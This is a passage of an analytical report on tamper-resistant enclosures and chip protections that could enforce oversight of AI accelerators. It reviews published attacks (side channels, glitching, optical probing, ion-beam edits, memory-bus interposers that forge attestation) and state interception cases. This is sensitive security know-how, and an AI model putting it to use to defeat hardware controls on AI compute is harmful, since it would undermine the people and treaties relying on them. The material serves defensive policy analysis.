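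Staat and colleagues use radio waves instead of a mesh. A transmitter inside a metal case sends out a signal, and a receiver measures its reflections. Inserting a tool changes the reflections, and a large enough change sets off the alarm. Under ideal conditions, their prototype detected a needle 0.1 mm thick pushed 16 mm into the case. In a running server, where fans and other parts disturb the signal, it reliably detected needles 1 mm thick pushed in 40 mm. A thinner tool might get in unnoticed. The tests also used only metal probes, as Petrie and Aarne point out, and metal disturbs radio waves more than plastic or glass does.

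The original radio design relied on attackers being unable to predict how tampering would change the signal. *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025) challenges this assumption, because a determined attacker might build or simulate a copy of the environment and practise until they can tamper without triggering the alarm. A state with thousands of identical servers would be well placed to do this. The paper proposes adding a panel inside the case that can change how it reflects radio waves, so that the device can keep altering the pattern the attacker has to match. Coverage is also a problem, because the radio waves must reach every place where an attacker might insert a tool.

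Jan Götte and Björn Scheuermann's "inertial" HSM spins the mesh at high speed around a stationary computer, so that an attacker has to work on a moving target. An accelerometer raises the alarm if the mesh slows down. Because the mesh moves, it can be coarse enough to make from commercial circuit boards. Their prototype showed that a coarse mesh and an automotive sensor gave a useful level of security. A coarse mesh can also have gaps for air, which would help cool a hot processor. But a spinning mesh needs power and wears out, and would be awkward to fit around a rack full of cables.

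As of 2026, nobody appears to have published a successful attack on a complete version of any of these designs. This is only weak evidence that they are secure, because they are research prototypes that protect nothing valuable, and their designers did most of the testing.

### How much an unbroken record proves

The 4758's record is better evidence because an independent group at Cambridge, with a motive to succeed, spent years on the device. But it is stronger evidence about cheap attacks than about expensive ones. If someone could have opened a 4758 for $10,000, the Cambridge group would probably have found out how.

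A university group's failure to open the 4758 should barely change anyone's estimate of what a state could do, because the group was almost as likely to fail whether or not a state could have succeeded. If a large state laboratory could have opened the device, a university group with a far smaller budget might still have failed, say, nine times out of ten. If nobody could have opened it, the group would have failed every time.

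Few other groups have the means to try opening the best enclosures. According to the Cambridge Security Group, hardware security research requires skills including physics, chemistry, materials science and signal processing, along with specially built equipment and laboratory practice. Testers also need sample devices they can destroy. Anderson says that friendly manufacturers sometimes gave his group samples of their competitors' products, but outsiders can't count on that.

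HSMs also attract fewer amateur attackers than other secure hardware. Tens of thousands are in use, compared with billions of smartcards and similar chips. Pirates attacked pay-TV cards to sell copies, and students did it to watch *Star Trek*, but no comparable group has had a reason to open a bank's security module. A criminal or an intelligence service that managed to open one would have good reason to keep it secret.

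IBM and Private Machines reveal little about their current designs, so the lack of a published break is weaker evidence of security for those devices than for the 4758. The best enclosures seem to defeat attackers with university budgets, but the public record doesn't settle whether they would defeat better-funded ones.

### Getting the heat out

A security module gives off little heat, whereas an accelerator can give off a kilowatt or more, all of which has to cross the enclosure. Petrie and colleagues made a rough calculation for a thick copper shell in direct contact with the chip. When heat flows straight through a slab, the temperature difference between its two faces is

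ΔT = P × L / (k × A)

where P is the power in watts, L the thickness of the slab, A its area and k the thermal conductivity of the material, which is 401 watts per metre per kelvin for copper. They took a 700 W chip of 820 mm², roughly the figures for Nvidia's H100, and 2 cm of copper. That gives 700 × 0.02 / (401 × 0.00082), or about 42 °C. If the cooling system holds the outside of the copper at 20 °C, the chip runs at 62 °C.

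An accelerator can tolerate that. *Space-CIM* (2026), which studies cooling for AI chips in space, uses safe limits of 95 °C for the processor and 85 °C for its memory. But 20 °C is a generous assumption for the outer face. If the memory runs as hot as the processor, the outer face has to stay below about 43 °C, which leaves little margin in a data centre that cools with warm water. The formula ignores the joints between layers, which would make the chip hotter, and the sideways spread of heat through the copper, which would make it cooler.

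Newer chips don't necessarily make this worse. Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 W, but spreads it over two dies of roughly 800 mm² each. The heat per square millimetre is slightly lower than in the example, so the same copper would give a temperature difference of about 37 °C.

The bigger problem is that a copper block needs a sensor to be a secure enclosure, and the 4758's mesh was a sheet of urethane. Plastics conduct heat about 2,000 times worse than copper, so a plastic film a hundredth of a millimetre thick would resist heat flow as much as the whole 2 cm of copper. A film a tenth of a millimetre thick would raise the chip's temperature by more than 400 °C, so a mesh like the 4758's can't go between an accelerator and its cooler. Petrie and Aarne say that anything placed there would have to be very thin and very thermally conductive, which suggests a ceramic or silicon sensor that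 somebody would first have to develop.

Designers can instead put the cooler inside the enclosure, but then something has to carry the heat through the wall. A rack of 72 accelerators at 1,200 W each gives off 86 kW. Removing that heat with water that warms by 10 °C takes about two litres a second, which at ordinary flow speeds requires a pipe 3 or 4 cm across. For comparison, the foil enclosure that Garb and colleagues studied is meant to detect a hole of 0.3 mm.

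Petrie and Aarne suggest sealing the cooling water inside the enclosure in a closed loop and passing its heat to outside water through a heat exchanger in the wall, so no pipe has to enter. For air-cooled machines, they suggest blowing the air through metal-coated foam that has no straight path for a tool, and monitoring the foam's shape by radio. Neither looks physically impossible, but the heat exchanger or foam would become part of the security boundary and need to be tested with it. Heat therefore makes it hard to wrap the 4758's design tightly around a single chip, but is much less of an obstacle for a shell around a server or rack.

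### Cables, repairs and false alarms

An H100 exchanges up to 900 gigabytes a second with neighbouring chips. If each accelerator has its own shell, all that traffic has to cross the shell, and every wire leaves a gap in the mesh and gives an attacker a place to eavesdrop. Encryption can prevent the eavesdropping. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting this traffic would take the equivalent of about 3% of an H100's computing power, and that encrypting the traffic between the chip and its memory would take 11%.

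According to VentureBeat, Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, announced in January 2026, encrypts every connection among the 72 accelerators and 36 ordinary processors in a rack. This protects the data in the cables but doesn't detect anyone drilling towards a chip.

A shell around the whole rack would keep most of the cables inside, but it would make repairs harder. If hardware faults were as frequent as in Meta's Llama 3 training run, they would interrupt a single accelerator about once every six or seven years and a rack of 72 about ten times a year. Restarting a machine fixes many of these faults. But if technicians have to open the rack even once or twice a year, someone has to supervise them, reset the sensors and confirm afterwards that nothing inside has changed.

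Petrie and Aarne would rather never open a shell after closing it. They suggest building in spare accelerators, much as solid-state drives contain spare memory. If one in ten of those interruptions meant a dead accelerator, a rack would lose about one a year, and five spares would keep it at full strength for five years at an extra cost of around 7%. By their rough guide, developers would accept an extra cost of 1–2% in typical circumstances, 5% to satisfy a regulation and 20% if top leaders backed the project. Spares are easier to use in Nvidia's rack, where every accelerator connects through central switches, than in Google's grid-like systems, where one dead chip disrupts its neighbours' traffic.

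False alarms could be a harder problem. Anderson lists vibration, electrical interference and power surges as causes, but says temperature is the worst. An accelerator heats up whenever it starts work and cools down when it stops. As with the foil covers, a sensor that isn't triggered by those swings may also fail to detect a careful intruder. O'Gara and colleagues add that even a low rate of false alerts can disrupt training across thousands of chips, because the chips work together on one task.

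Someone might also set off the alarms on purpose. In their interim report, Petrie and colleagues required that nobody be able to trigger the tamper response maliciously at scale. A rival who found a way to set off every sensor in a data centre could destroy billions of dollars' worth of accelerators without stealing or unlocking any of them, so even an owner that never intends to cheat has good reason to fear a self-destruct mechanism.

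### What people have built for accelerators

Hardly anyone has publicly tested a complete enclosure on a modern accelerator. O'Gara and colleagues wrote in 2025 that researchers had not extensively tried existing tamper protections on high-performance AI chips, because most earlier work concerned smartcards and other low-power devices. In 2024, the flexHEG group was building a demonstration from off-the-shelf parts for under $5,000 a unit, but did not intend it to meet all the group's security requirements.

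A start-up called TamperSec is working on the enclosure itself. In a recruitment notice on the forum LessWrong, jonathan h wrote that its product prevents modifications to AI chips at the scale of nanometres. The same notice advertised for an engineer to design and prototype hardware, which suggests the product was still in development. The claim needs to be supported by independent test results.

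*Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs*, a 2025 talk at the security conference BSides Las Vegas, reported eight trials of small explosive charges, most of them on or near an Nvidia P100, a data-centre accelerator. The trials tested only the destructive response. Four destroyed the chip, one knocked it loose, and three left it intact or had no clear effect, depending on the arrangement. The speaker concluded that a properly placed charge works reliably, but only a few trials used the arrangements that worked. The charges cost about $9 each, a tiny fraction of the price of an accelerator.

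These trials don't show that a device could detect an intruder and destroy itself in time, because no tamper sensor set off the charges. The speaker also left containment, permits and transport certification for future work. A false alarm that sets off an explosive near a technician is far more serious than one that only ruins a chip.

Security standards now exceed what products offer. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), which describes protection for the most sensitive AI systems, calls for shielded rack enclosures and for accelerators that protect models even when someone physically attacks the hardware. The shielding mainly stops radio signals from leaking out, and a shielded rack doesn't necessarily detect an intruder.

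One approach avoids having to enclose the hot chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes a gateway that records a cryptographic fingerprint of everything passing between a data centre and the outside world. Inspectors can later ask the operator to reproduce a sample of the work. A cluster of 100,000 accelerators serving AI models would send out about 40 gigabytes a second, which ordinary network hardware can handle. A few cool, compact gateways would be far easier to enclose than 100,000 accelerators. But the scheme depends on there being no hidden connection out of the building, and according to the paper, the main technical challenge at full scale becomes physical security and adversarial testing.

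### A test that would settle more of it

A useful test would give an independent team working accelerators in finished enclosures and have it try to defeat the enclosures. The team should have the design documents, since a state might steal them, and enough spare units to ruin some while learning. It should try separately to copy a key, to get an unrestricted accelerator that still works, and to leave no trace. The testers would need to publish how many hours and units each attempt took, because a single success after two years is very different from an attack that can be repeated in an afternoon.

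The accelerators should run at full load throughout, or the test will miss the problems that heat causes the sensors. If chip manufacturers won't cooperate, O'Gara and colleagues suggest starting with FPGAs, chips that a buyer can reconfigure. Those would be good enough for trying out a mesh or an alarm, but they wouldn't show how the real accelerator behaves under attack.

Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a project with suitable rules. The company is fitting verification equipment to two servers with eight H100s each at a government-funded research institute. The institute sets the test plan without first showing it to the company, and the two sides agree before testing on how to publish the results, including failures. The listed attacks include physical tampering.

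The project doesn't test a Level 4 enclosure, though. Its first version relies mainly on security chips, network monitoring and the processors' own trusted execution environments. Lucid acknowledges that 16 accelerators are not a frontier cluster and that the result won't be fit for a treaty. It also cites a progress review in which the engineering firm Amodo graded work on physical security as "not on track".

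Even if a team attacks 20 enclosures in a well-run test and fails every time, the true success rate could still be as high as 14% at the usual 95% confidence level. A state with that success rate would ruin about six accelerators for each one it unlocked, and it might accept that loss. To show with the same confidence that false alarms occur less than once per thousand enclosures a year, engineers would have to run 3,000 enclosures for a year without a false alarm. That is a large trial for a laboratory but a small order for a company building a data centre, so the false-alarm rate may not be known until the first big customer is using the enclosures.

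## What attacks on the chip itself show

An intruder who gets through a secure enclosure still has to attack the chip inside, and most modern processors have some protection of their own. When a processor starts, a secure boot routine checks that the manufacturer has signed the firmware before running it. Tiny fuses, which the manufacturer can set only once, store keys and settings, such as whether the debugging port works. Many server processors also encrypt the data they send to memory. Chips for bank cards and similar uses often have a fine wire mesh over their circuits, plus sensors that detect light and sudden changes in voltage.

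Researchers have attacked the protections built into chips far more often than enclosures, because the chips are cheap and anyone can buy them. Researchers can measure a chip's unintended signals, cause errors in it, read its data through the back of the chip, or change its wiring. In 2025 they also showed that a much simpler attack, tapping the connection between a processor and its memory, could break the protections on most current servers.

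### Side channels

A transistor uses a little current each time it switches, so the power a chip draws and the radio noise it gives off vary slightly with the numbers it is processing. An attacker can record these variations with an oscilloscope and a small probe while the chip uses a key, often thousands of times, and work out the key statistically. Basic equipment costs a few hundred dollars, and a good laboratory set-up tens of thousands. The measurements can take from minutes to weeks. They rarely damage the chip because they don't alter it.

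In 2024 Thomas Roche of NinjaLab, a French security company, used radio emissions to copy a key from a YubiKey 5, a small device that people plug into a computer to log in. He had to open its plastic case, but needed only a few minutes of measurements and about $11,000 of equipment. The flaw was in a cryptographic library from the German chipmaker Infineon, where the duration of one calculation depended on a secret number. Evaluators had missed it for 14 years, through about 80 high-level security certifications.

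Careful design does help. At the end of July 2025 Raspberry Pi, a British maker of small computers, invited researchers to extract an encryption key from its RP2350 through side channels. The RP2350 is a microcontroller, a small computer on one chip, and costs about a dollar. Its encryption code splits each sensitive value into several random parts, so that no single measurement reveals much. Almost six months later nobody had won, according to Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 Hacking Challenge 2*, and the company made the task easier by removing another defence, which randomised the chip's memory accesses.

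A closed enclosure with shielding and a filtered power supply, like the IBM 4758's, blocks most of these signals. Once the enclosure is open, electrical noise from an accelerator drawing 700 W could hide them, but the owner can reduce the noise by leaving the main processor idle while the security circuits work. A side channel only reveals secrets. To lift a restriction, the attacker needs a secret that unlocks it, such as the key that signs licences, and a well-designed accelerator wouldn't contain that key.

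### Faults

An attacker can also disturb a chip while it runs a security check. A brief drop in voltage, an electromagnetic pulse or a laser flash can make the chip skip an instruction or misread a value, and it may then accept firmware it should have rejected. Equipment for voltage attacks can cost less than $100, while commercial laser systems cost far more. Finding the right moment may take weeks of automated trial and error. Most failed attempts only crash the chip, but too much voltage or light can destroy it.

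Raspberry Pi had already tested the RP2350 against this kind of attack in a 2024 competition, in which contestants had to recover a 128-bit secret from the chip's write-once memory. *Security through Transparency* (Muench, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) lists the chip's defences, including a glitch detector and a "redundancy coprocessor" that double-checks decisions made during start-up. Contestants could use a test board that made the chip's power and clock connections easy to reach (Keysight, *Security Highlight*, 2025).

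Nobody claimed Raspberry Pi's $10,000 prize for hacking its RP2350 chip by the first deadline, so the company doubled it and extended the competition to the end of the year. By then there were five successful attacks, according to *Raspberry Pi Announces the Winners of Its RP2350 Capture the Flag Contest*. Four were valid entries, and each won the full $20,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *Raspberry Pi's RP2350 Hacking Challenge results announced*. The other came from Hextree, a security firm that Raspberry Pi had hired to make sure there would be some useful results.

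Four of the five attacks caused faults in the chip. Aedan Cullen disturbed the power to the write-once memory while the chip was reading its settings, and the chip started up with a debugging connection that those settings should have disabled. Marius Muench used voltage glitches to run his own code. Kévin Courdesses did the same with a laser he had built, and Hextree used electromagnetic pulses. Eben Upton, Raspberry Pi's chief executive, afterwards lowered his estimates of how well the glitch detection worked and how much a laser attack costs. The company later fixed several of the flaws in a new version of the chip, but couldn't change the circuits in chips it had already sold.

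A fault lasts only an instant, so an owner who uses one to bypass a restriction may have to repeat it every time the device starts. Attackers can automate this. In 2011 hobbyists discovered that a very short pulse on the reset line of an Xbox 360 could make the console accept unsigned software. Sellers soon offered small add-on boards that sent the pulse at each start and kept trying until it worked. Finding the attack took expertise, but afterwards anyone who could solder a few wires could use it.

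That is a good reason to doubt that physical attacks always remain specialist work. But an Xbox has no tamper-respondent shell. Attackers would have to get through the shell of every enclosed accelerator to attach such a board, unless they could inject the fault through the power cable.

### Reading a chip through its back

Manufacturers used to mount most chips with the wiring facing up, so designers of security chips put the protective mesh on top. They now mount most high-performance chips face down, which leaves the back of the silicon facing outwards, usually with only a lid or a cooler over it. Silicon blocks visible light but lets near-infrared light through. An attacker can shine an infrared laser at a transistor from behind and use a microscope to detect the slight changes in reflection as the transistor's voltage changes, without touching the circuit.

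Chipmakers use the same microscopes to look for faults in their own products. New ones are very expensive, but laboratories rent them out by the hour. The attacker may not need to read much data. Anderson explains in *Tamper Resistance* that following any one bit of the data through a computation is enough to recover the key in common encryption methods such as AES and RSA.

In 2017 Shahin Tajik and colleagues at the Technical University of Berlin used optical probing on a Xilinx Kintex-7, a reconfigurable chip (FPGA) that decrypts its configuration data as it starts. They read the data after the chip had decrypted it. The attack took fewer than ten working days, including the time to find the relevant circuits, and they didn't have to grind the silicon down.

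A year later several of the same researchers attacked a newer Xilinx chip that kept its key in battery-backed memory. They warmed the memory with a laser and measured tiny changes in the current it drew, which revealed all 256 bits of the key. Developing the attack took less than seven hours. The rest of the chip was off during the attack, so its own alarms could not respond. In an enclosure with its own battery-powered sensors, those sensors would still have been running.

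AMD's security bulletin *Optical Side-Channel Probing of the Internal Configuration Access Port (ICAP)* (September 2026) describes a similar attack by Antonio Saavedra on an Artix-7 FPGA. Some customers add their own decryption circuit to these chips, and Saavedra read the decrypted data as it passed from that circuit to the port that reconfigures the chip. AMD believes related chips have the same weakness in principle. It considers the attack outside the threat model for these products, and suggests that customers at higher risk use tamper-evident or tamper-responsive enclosures, or potting that makes the back of the chip harder to reach.

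Optical probing can leave a chip working, but some other ways of reading a chip destroy it. In the RP2350 competition, a team from the security company IOActive took the chip apart and imaged it with a FIB. Bits appeared lighter or darker depending on their value, because they held charge differently. The simplest form of this method reads neighbouring bits in combined pairs, so it doesn't immediately reveal the whole secret.

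### Rewiring a chip with an ion beam

A focused ion beam (FIB) tool fires a narrow beam of charged atoms, usually gallium, at a chip in a vacuum. The beam can cut a wire or, with a suitable gas in the chamber, deposit metal to make a new connection. Chip designers use it to test a repair on a prototype before they pay for a new production run. The edit may take hours, but working out where to make it can take months. A small error or a build-up of electric charge can destroy the chip.

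In 2010 Christopher Tarnovsky, an American engineer who had worked in pay-TV security, described how he had broken into an Infineon SLE 66 security chip. Some PCs used chips from this family to store encryption keys. Tarnovsky dissolved the chip's packaging with acid, used a focused ion beam (FIB) to get past the protective mesh, and placed a fine needle on the wires carrying its data. The work took him about six months. Infineon replied that it had known such an attack was possible, but that few users were at risk because the attack took so much skill.

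In 2013, Clemens Helfmeier, Dmitry Nedospasov, Tarnovsky and colleagues attacked a security chip through its back, which avoided the mesh. They tapped decrypted data inside the processor, and in another attack they changed the chip's security settings to values of their choice. An accelerator's owner would want the second kind of change because it persists when the device restarts. But it alters only one chip, so the owner would have to repeat the FIB work on every other chip.

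### Tapping the memory of servers

The 2025 attacks all used an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its socket, to access the data passing between a server's processor and its memory. None of them needed a microscope. The attacks targeted trusted execution environments (TEEs): Intel's SGX, which protects a single program, and Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV, which protect a whole virtual machine.

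| Attack | Target | Equipment cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Intel SGX, older DDR4 memory | Under $1,000 | Copied an attestation key |
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV, DDR4 memory | Under €50 | Read and altered protected data |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, newer DDR5 memory | Under $1,000 | Copied Intel attestation keys and a signing key from a protected AMD virtual machine |

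*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes the attack most relevant to AI hardware. Intel's memory encryption is deterministic, so the same data in the same place always looks the same when encrypted. The researchers recorded the encrypted forms of known values to build a dictionary, then used it to recognise values moving to and from memory while Intel's software was signing a report. A single signature revealed the signing key. With that key, they could sign reports that appeared to come from a secure, fully updated Intel machine, even when nothing was protected.

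The attack also required control of the server's operating system, which the server's owner already has. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes the attack as taking three minutes, though that can't include development time.

Chuang and colleagues then ran work on an accelerator without TEE protection while passing the check for Nvidia's Confidential Computing. They didn't have to break into the Nvidia chip, because they forged the Intel processor's report and presented an Nvidia report from a different computer as if it came from theirs. Unless something ties the two reports to the same machine, a hardware control that relies on such reports could fail in the same way, even if the accelerator guards its key well.

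The Battering RAM attack uses an interposer, built by researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium and the University of Birmingham, that redirects the processor's memory requests while the computer is running, giving access to data that should be off limits. AMD and Intel had already blocked an earlier attack by the same team by checking for such redirection at start-up, but the new interposer starts redirecting only after that check. KU Leuven says that the attack leaves no trace and that data-centre maintenance staff could carry it out.

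These attacks did not change the manufacturers' position. Intel (2025) replied to WireTap and Battering RAM that its memory encryption was never meant to stop attackers with this kind of physical access, and said it did not plan to issue a CVE, the usual public identifier for a security flaw. It did recommend an integrity mode on newer Xeon processors for additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that such attacks are out of scope, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigation.

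The manufacturers had been open about these limits, but some customers had relied on the TEEs anyway. Chuang and colleagues broke into services on blockchain networks that let anyone add a server if its TEE produced a valid report. Some of these projects had argued, with some basis, that physical attacks needed expensive laboratory equipment. In *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (2019), Lee and colleagues had used an interposer and a signal analyser to see which memory addresses a protected program was using. Chuang and colleagues cited a cost of around $170,000 for such set-ups. They built their own for less than a hundredth of that, using second-hand equipment, tweezers and a soldering iron, so the first published cost of an attack is a poor guide to what the next attacker will pay.

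The weakness in the encryption came from a trade-off to protect more memory. Intel's earlier design for PCs did not have the weakness, but it could protect only 512 MB, whereas the server version supports up to 1 TB. Intel has indicated that it can't fix the encryption on existing processors with an update. New chips can have stronger encryption. ServeTheHome reports that at the Hot Chips conference in 2026, AMD described a Versal Premium chip that can encrypt memory with changing counters, which prevent an attacker from replaying old data.

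### Keys taken from fuses

Two reports from 2026 describe researchers who extracted keys from fuses without a microscope, although keys stored this way are supposed to be especially hard to extract.

Unmitigated Risk, a computer security blog, reports that the researcher Mark Ermolov extracted the SGX Global Wrapping Key from an Intel Gemini Lake processor on 31 March by running his own microcode, the lowest-level instructions inside the processor. Intel can't replace the key in existing chips because it is in the hardware. As its name suggests, the key is not unique to one processor, so it could help against others of the same type. But Gemini Lake processors were low-power chips for cheap PCs, and a second-hand report about them is not evidence that anyone can read the keys in Intel's current server chips.

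*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes an attack on AMD's EPYC Milan server processors. A flaw in how the chip decrypts firmware let the researchers run code on its built-in security processor. A second flaw then gave them access to the chip's fuses, where they read the secret from which it derives its attestation keys. Anyone with that secret can produce valid attestation reports for any firmware version, including versions that fix the flaws.

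An enclosure would not have stopped either attack if the owner could still load software onto the processor. AMD could in principle have prevented the Milan attack by designing the fuse circuit to block all requests for the secret, even those from its own security processor.

### How much protection small features give

Modern accelerators are harder to probe and edit than the chips in these cases. Tarnovsky's Infineon chip had features more than 100 nanometres across, and Saavedra's FPGA was made on a 28-nanometre process. Nvidia's H100 is made on a much newer process, on which the closest wires are about 30 nanometres apart from centre to centre. A common gallium FIB can focus its beam more finely than that, but a hole deep enough to reach a wire and hold a new connection is usually 100 nanometres or more across. An edit to one of the finest wires would therefore probably hit its neighbours.

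Optical probing has a similar problem. Even with special lenses, an infrared spot is about 200 nanometres across, or roughly 0.03 square micrometres in area. A bit of the densest on-chip memory takes up about 0.02 square micrometres on a process like the H100's, so the signals from adjacent bits overlap.

The chip's layers also make attacks harder. More than a dozen layers of metal wiring block access to an accelerator's transistors from the front. An attacker who wants to edit the circuits from the back first has to remove most of the silicon covering them. Silicon carries heat away from the transistors, so a chip with a thinned patch may work in the laboratory but fail after a few months at full load. Some newer processes, such as Intel's 18A, put the power wiring on the back of the chip, which blocks much of the infrared light used to probe circuits from that side.

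But an attacker can target larger features instead of the smallest ones. Wires in the upper layers are much wider, and a fuse has to be large enough to carry the current that blows it. The circuit that enforces a hardware control may also sit on a separate security chip, which manufacturers often make on an older, cheaper process. Designers can respond by routing important signals through the lowest layers and making several circuits enforce the same rule, so that a single cut is not enough.

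Chipmakers also keep developing tools to image and cut smaller features, because they have to find faults in their own newest chips. FIBs that use neon or helium are more precise than gallium ones, and electron beams can resolve details that infrared light can't. An H100's features are probably too small for the older equipment that universities and hobbyists can afford, but it would be unwise to assume they are too small for the equipment in a leading chip factory.

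### A sensor on the back of the chip

In November 2026 AMD announced its Versal "TR" devices, a range of chips with protection against attacks through the back of the chip (reprinted in TechPowerUp's *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems*). AMD bonds a second piece of silicon containing sensors over the entire back of the main chip. It says the sensors detect physical attacks, and that the device won't start if someone has tampered with the protective layer or removed it. The devices also have better glitch detectors, and a sensor for ageing memory cells that is meant to help protect keys.

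AMD calls the devices tamper-resistant, but a chip that senses an attack and refuses to start is closer to tamper-respondent. The announcement does not specify whether the chip also erases its keys, or what happens if an attack begins while the chip is running. An attacker might use a fault to make the chip skip the check on its protective layer, which may be one reason AMD improved the glitch detectors at the same time.

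The design could solve part of the heat problem, because silicon conducts heat far better than the plastic mesh in an HSM. Take the earlier example of a 700 W chip with an area of 820 mm², and add a layer of silicon 0.7 mm thick. With a conductivity of about 150 watts per metre per kelvin, the layer would make the chip roughly 4 °C hotter:

700 × 0.0007 / (150 × 0.00082) ≈ 4 °C

Thinner silicon would add less, though the bond between the two pieces would add some. Most accelerators could tolerate that. Manufacturers already stack large pieces of silicon in some accelerators, so the construction isn't unusual either.

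The Versal devices are too slow to replace data-centre accelerators. The fastest will perform up to 369 trillion 8-bit operations a second, less than a fifth of an H100's rate. *AMD launches tamper-resistant Versal chips for security* (Sugue, 2026) lists defence, critical infrastructure, data-centre networking and financial technology among the target markets. One of these chips might still serve as the guarantee processor next to an accelerator. AMD expects to provide the first samples in the second half of 2027 and start production in the first half of 2028, so independent researchers will have to wait to test the sensors.

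### How much of this applies to an enclosed accelerator

Researchers choose cheap targets partly because they expect to ruin some. Fifty RP2350s cost about $50, while fifty H100s at around $30,000 each would cost $1.5 million. Anderson points out that manufacturers design the typical microcontroller to stop only "clever outsiders", the weakest attackers in IBM's ranking. How quickly researchers broke the RP2350 is therefore a poor guide to how long a chip designed to resist states would last. But $1.5 million is a small sum for a government, and the lack of published microscope and FIB attacks on accelerators may reflect researchers' budgets as much as the strength of the chips.

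An enclosure would have hindered most of the physical attacks described here. Fitting an interposer requires opening the server, so the 2025 results are a good argument for enclosing the server. Even without an enclosure, an accelerator's main memory is harder to tap than a server's, because it sits in the same package as the processor and has no socket. Nvidia leaves that memory unencrypted for this reason, so an intruder who managed to probe inside the package could read the data directly.

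The physical attacks differ in how much of the protection an intruder must remove and what an accelerator's owner could gain.

| Attack | Access needed | Does the chip survive? | Possible gain for the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side channels | Close to the chip, if the shell blocks signals | Almost always | A copied key |
| Faults | Close to the chip, unless the fault can enter through the power supply | Usually | A copied key, or a check skipped until the next restart |
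| Optical probing | The back of the chip, with the cooler removed | Often | A copied key or decrypted firmware |
| FIB editing | Bare silicon inside a vacuum chamber | Uncertain | A lasting change to one chip |
| Memory tapping | The memory connections | Almost always | A copied key or other protected data |

Without its cooler, an accelerator at full power would overheat within seconds, a problem that the small chips in most of these experiments did not have. The attacker would have to run it slowly, use a transparent cooler, or keep only the security circuits busy.

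If the enclosure detects the intruder and erases the keys in time, no key is left for an attacker to find with a side channel or microscope. Keys stored in fuses are an exception, because they remain after the power has gone. A designer who relies on fuses has to make the device destroy them when the alarm goes off, or combine each fuse key with another that the enclosure can erase, so that neither is any use alone.

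After the keys are gone, an owner could still try to remove a restriction with a FIB, but would then have to put the chip back on a board with its cooler and high-speed connections and get it working at full load. None of the published attacks described here attempted that last step on a data-centre accelerator.

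## What governments can do that public researchers cannot

The researchers who attacked the chips described so far mostly worked in small teams, for weeks or months, on parts they could afford to ruin. A government could use far more people and hardware. At about $30,000 each, 1,000 accelerators to practise on would cost it $30 million, and it may already own them. Petrie and Aarne expect a covert state programme to involve hundreds of specialists. They estimate that adapting existing tamper-evident methods to accelerators would take 2–10 person-years, and designing an open guarantee processor 10–40. By these estimates, a team of 200 attackers would do at least four times as much work in one year as both design projects need in total.

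Governments have some advantages that are hard to buy. A government can order domestic chip companies to lend it their failure-analysis laboratories, where engineers probe faulty chips made on the newest processes. It controls its own customs service, and its spies may be able to get the design documents. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) takes a clandestine project with $1 billion as its main attacker and treats a state as even harder to defend against. A state may have helped to design or make the chip, and may know of unpublished weaknesses in cryptography.

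No public evidence shows that a state has used these advantages to open an enclosure like the IBM 4758's. The known cases involve other equipment, and most were leaked or became public decades later.

### Altering equipment on its way to the buyer

From about 1976 to 1984, Soviet intelligence had listening devices in 16 IBM Selectric typewriters at the US embassy in Moscow and the consulate in Leningrad. *Learning from the Enemy* (Maneki, 2012), a history published by the US National Security Agency (NSA), describes how each device was hidden inside a metal bar that looked solid. The device sensed the movements of the arms that positioned the typing ball, turned each keystroke into a four-bit code, and sent the codes out by radio in short bursts. NSA engineers thought a skilled technician could install one in half an hour, most likely while Soviet customs officials had the typewriter.

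The designers evidently knew how American inspectors worked. The devices transmitted in the same band as local television stations, and their operators could switch them off when an inspection team was nearby. The devices went through five versions. In 1978 an American technician X-rayed some typewriters but looked only at the power components, where he expected to find any changes. The devices in use then ran on batteries, so he missed them.

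The NSA began its own search, Project GUNMAN, after an ally found a different Soviet device in one of its embassies in 1983. It shipped about 10 tons of replacement equipment to Moscow, took the old equipment home, and compared X-rays of each item with X-rays of normal ones. In July 1984, a technician noticed an extra coil on a typewriter's power switch and won a $5,000 bonus for the find.

GUNMAN is strong evidence that a state will spend years refining a physical attack and designing it to evade its opponent's inspections. It is weaker evidence that a state could defeat a secure enclosure, because the typewriters had no mesh or alarm and the State Department had done nothing to protect them.

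The NSA protected the replacement equipment much better. It coated components so that tampering would show, sealed the equipment in plastic bags that it believed the Soviet Union could not copy, and put microscopic marks on the staples in the wrapping. As far as the NSA knew, nobody interfered with the equipment on the way. But the NSA had kept the shipment's purpose secret, and guards or couriers accompanied it for much of the journey, so Soviet intelligence may never have tried.

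American agencies have intercepted equipment too. In an internal NSA article from June 2010, a manager described diverting servers and routers on their way to foreign customers. NSA staff installed implants at a secret location, repacked the boxes and sent them on. One implant contacted the agency several months later. Edward Snowden leaked the article, and the journalist Glenn Greenwald published it in 2014. It shows that the NSA could do this without the buyer noticing, but an ordinary router has no tamper sensors to get past.

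An accelerator's enclosure therefore needs to be working before the accelerator leaves the factory. O'Gara and colleagues suggest keeping the enclosure's sensors powered throughout shipping, much as shippers keep some goods refrigerated.

### Owning the manufacturer

Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold encryption machines to more than 120 countries. *The intelligence coup of the century* (Miller, 2020) used leaked internal histories to show that the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, had secretly bought the company in 1970. They paid about $5.75 million, or roughly $50 million in today's money. According to Crypto Museum, the CIA became the sole owner in 1994.

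The NSA was already designing Crypto's products before the purchase, starting with the H-460 of 1967. The agency weakened the mathematics instead of adding an obvious back door. The machine's output looked random but repeated itself often enough for the NSA's computers to find the pattern. This sometimes cut months of codebreaking to seconds. Friendly governments received secure versions. At times in the 1980s, about 40% of the foreign government messages that the NSA decoded came from Crypto machines.

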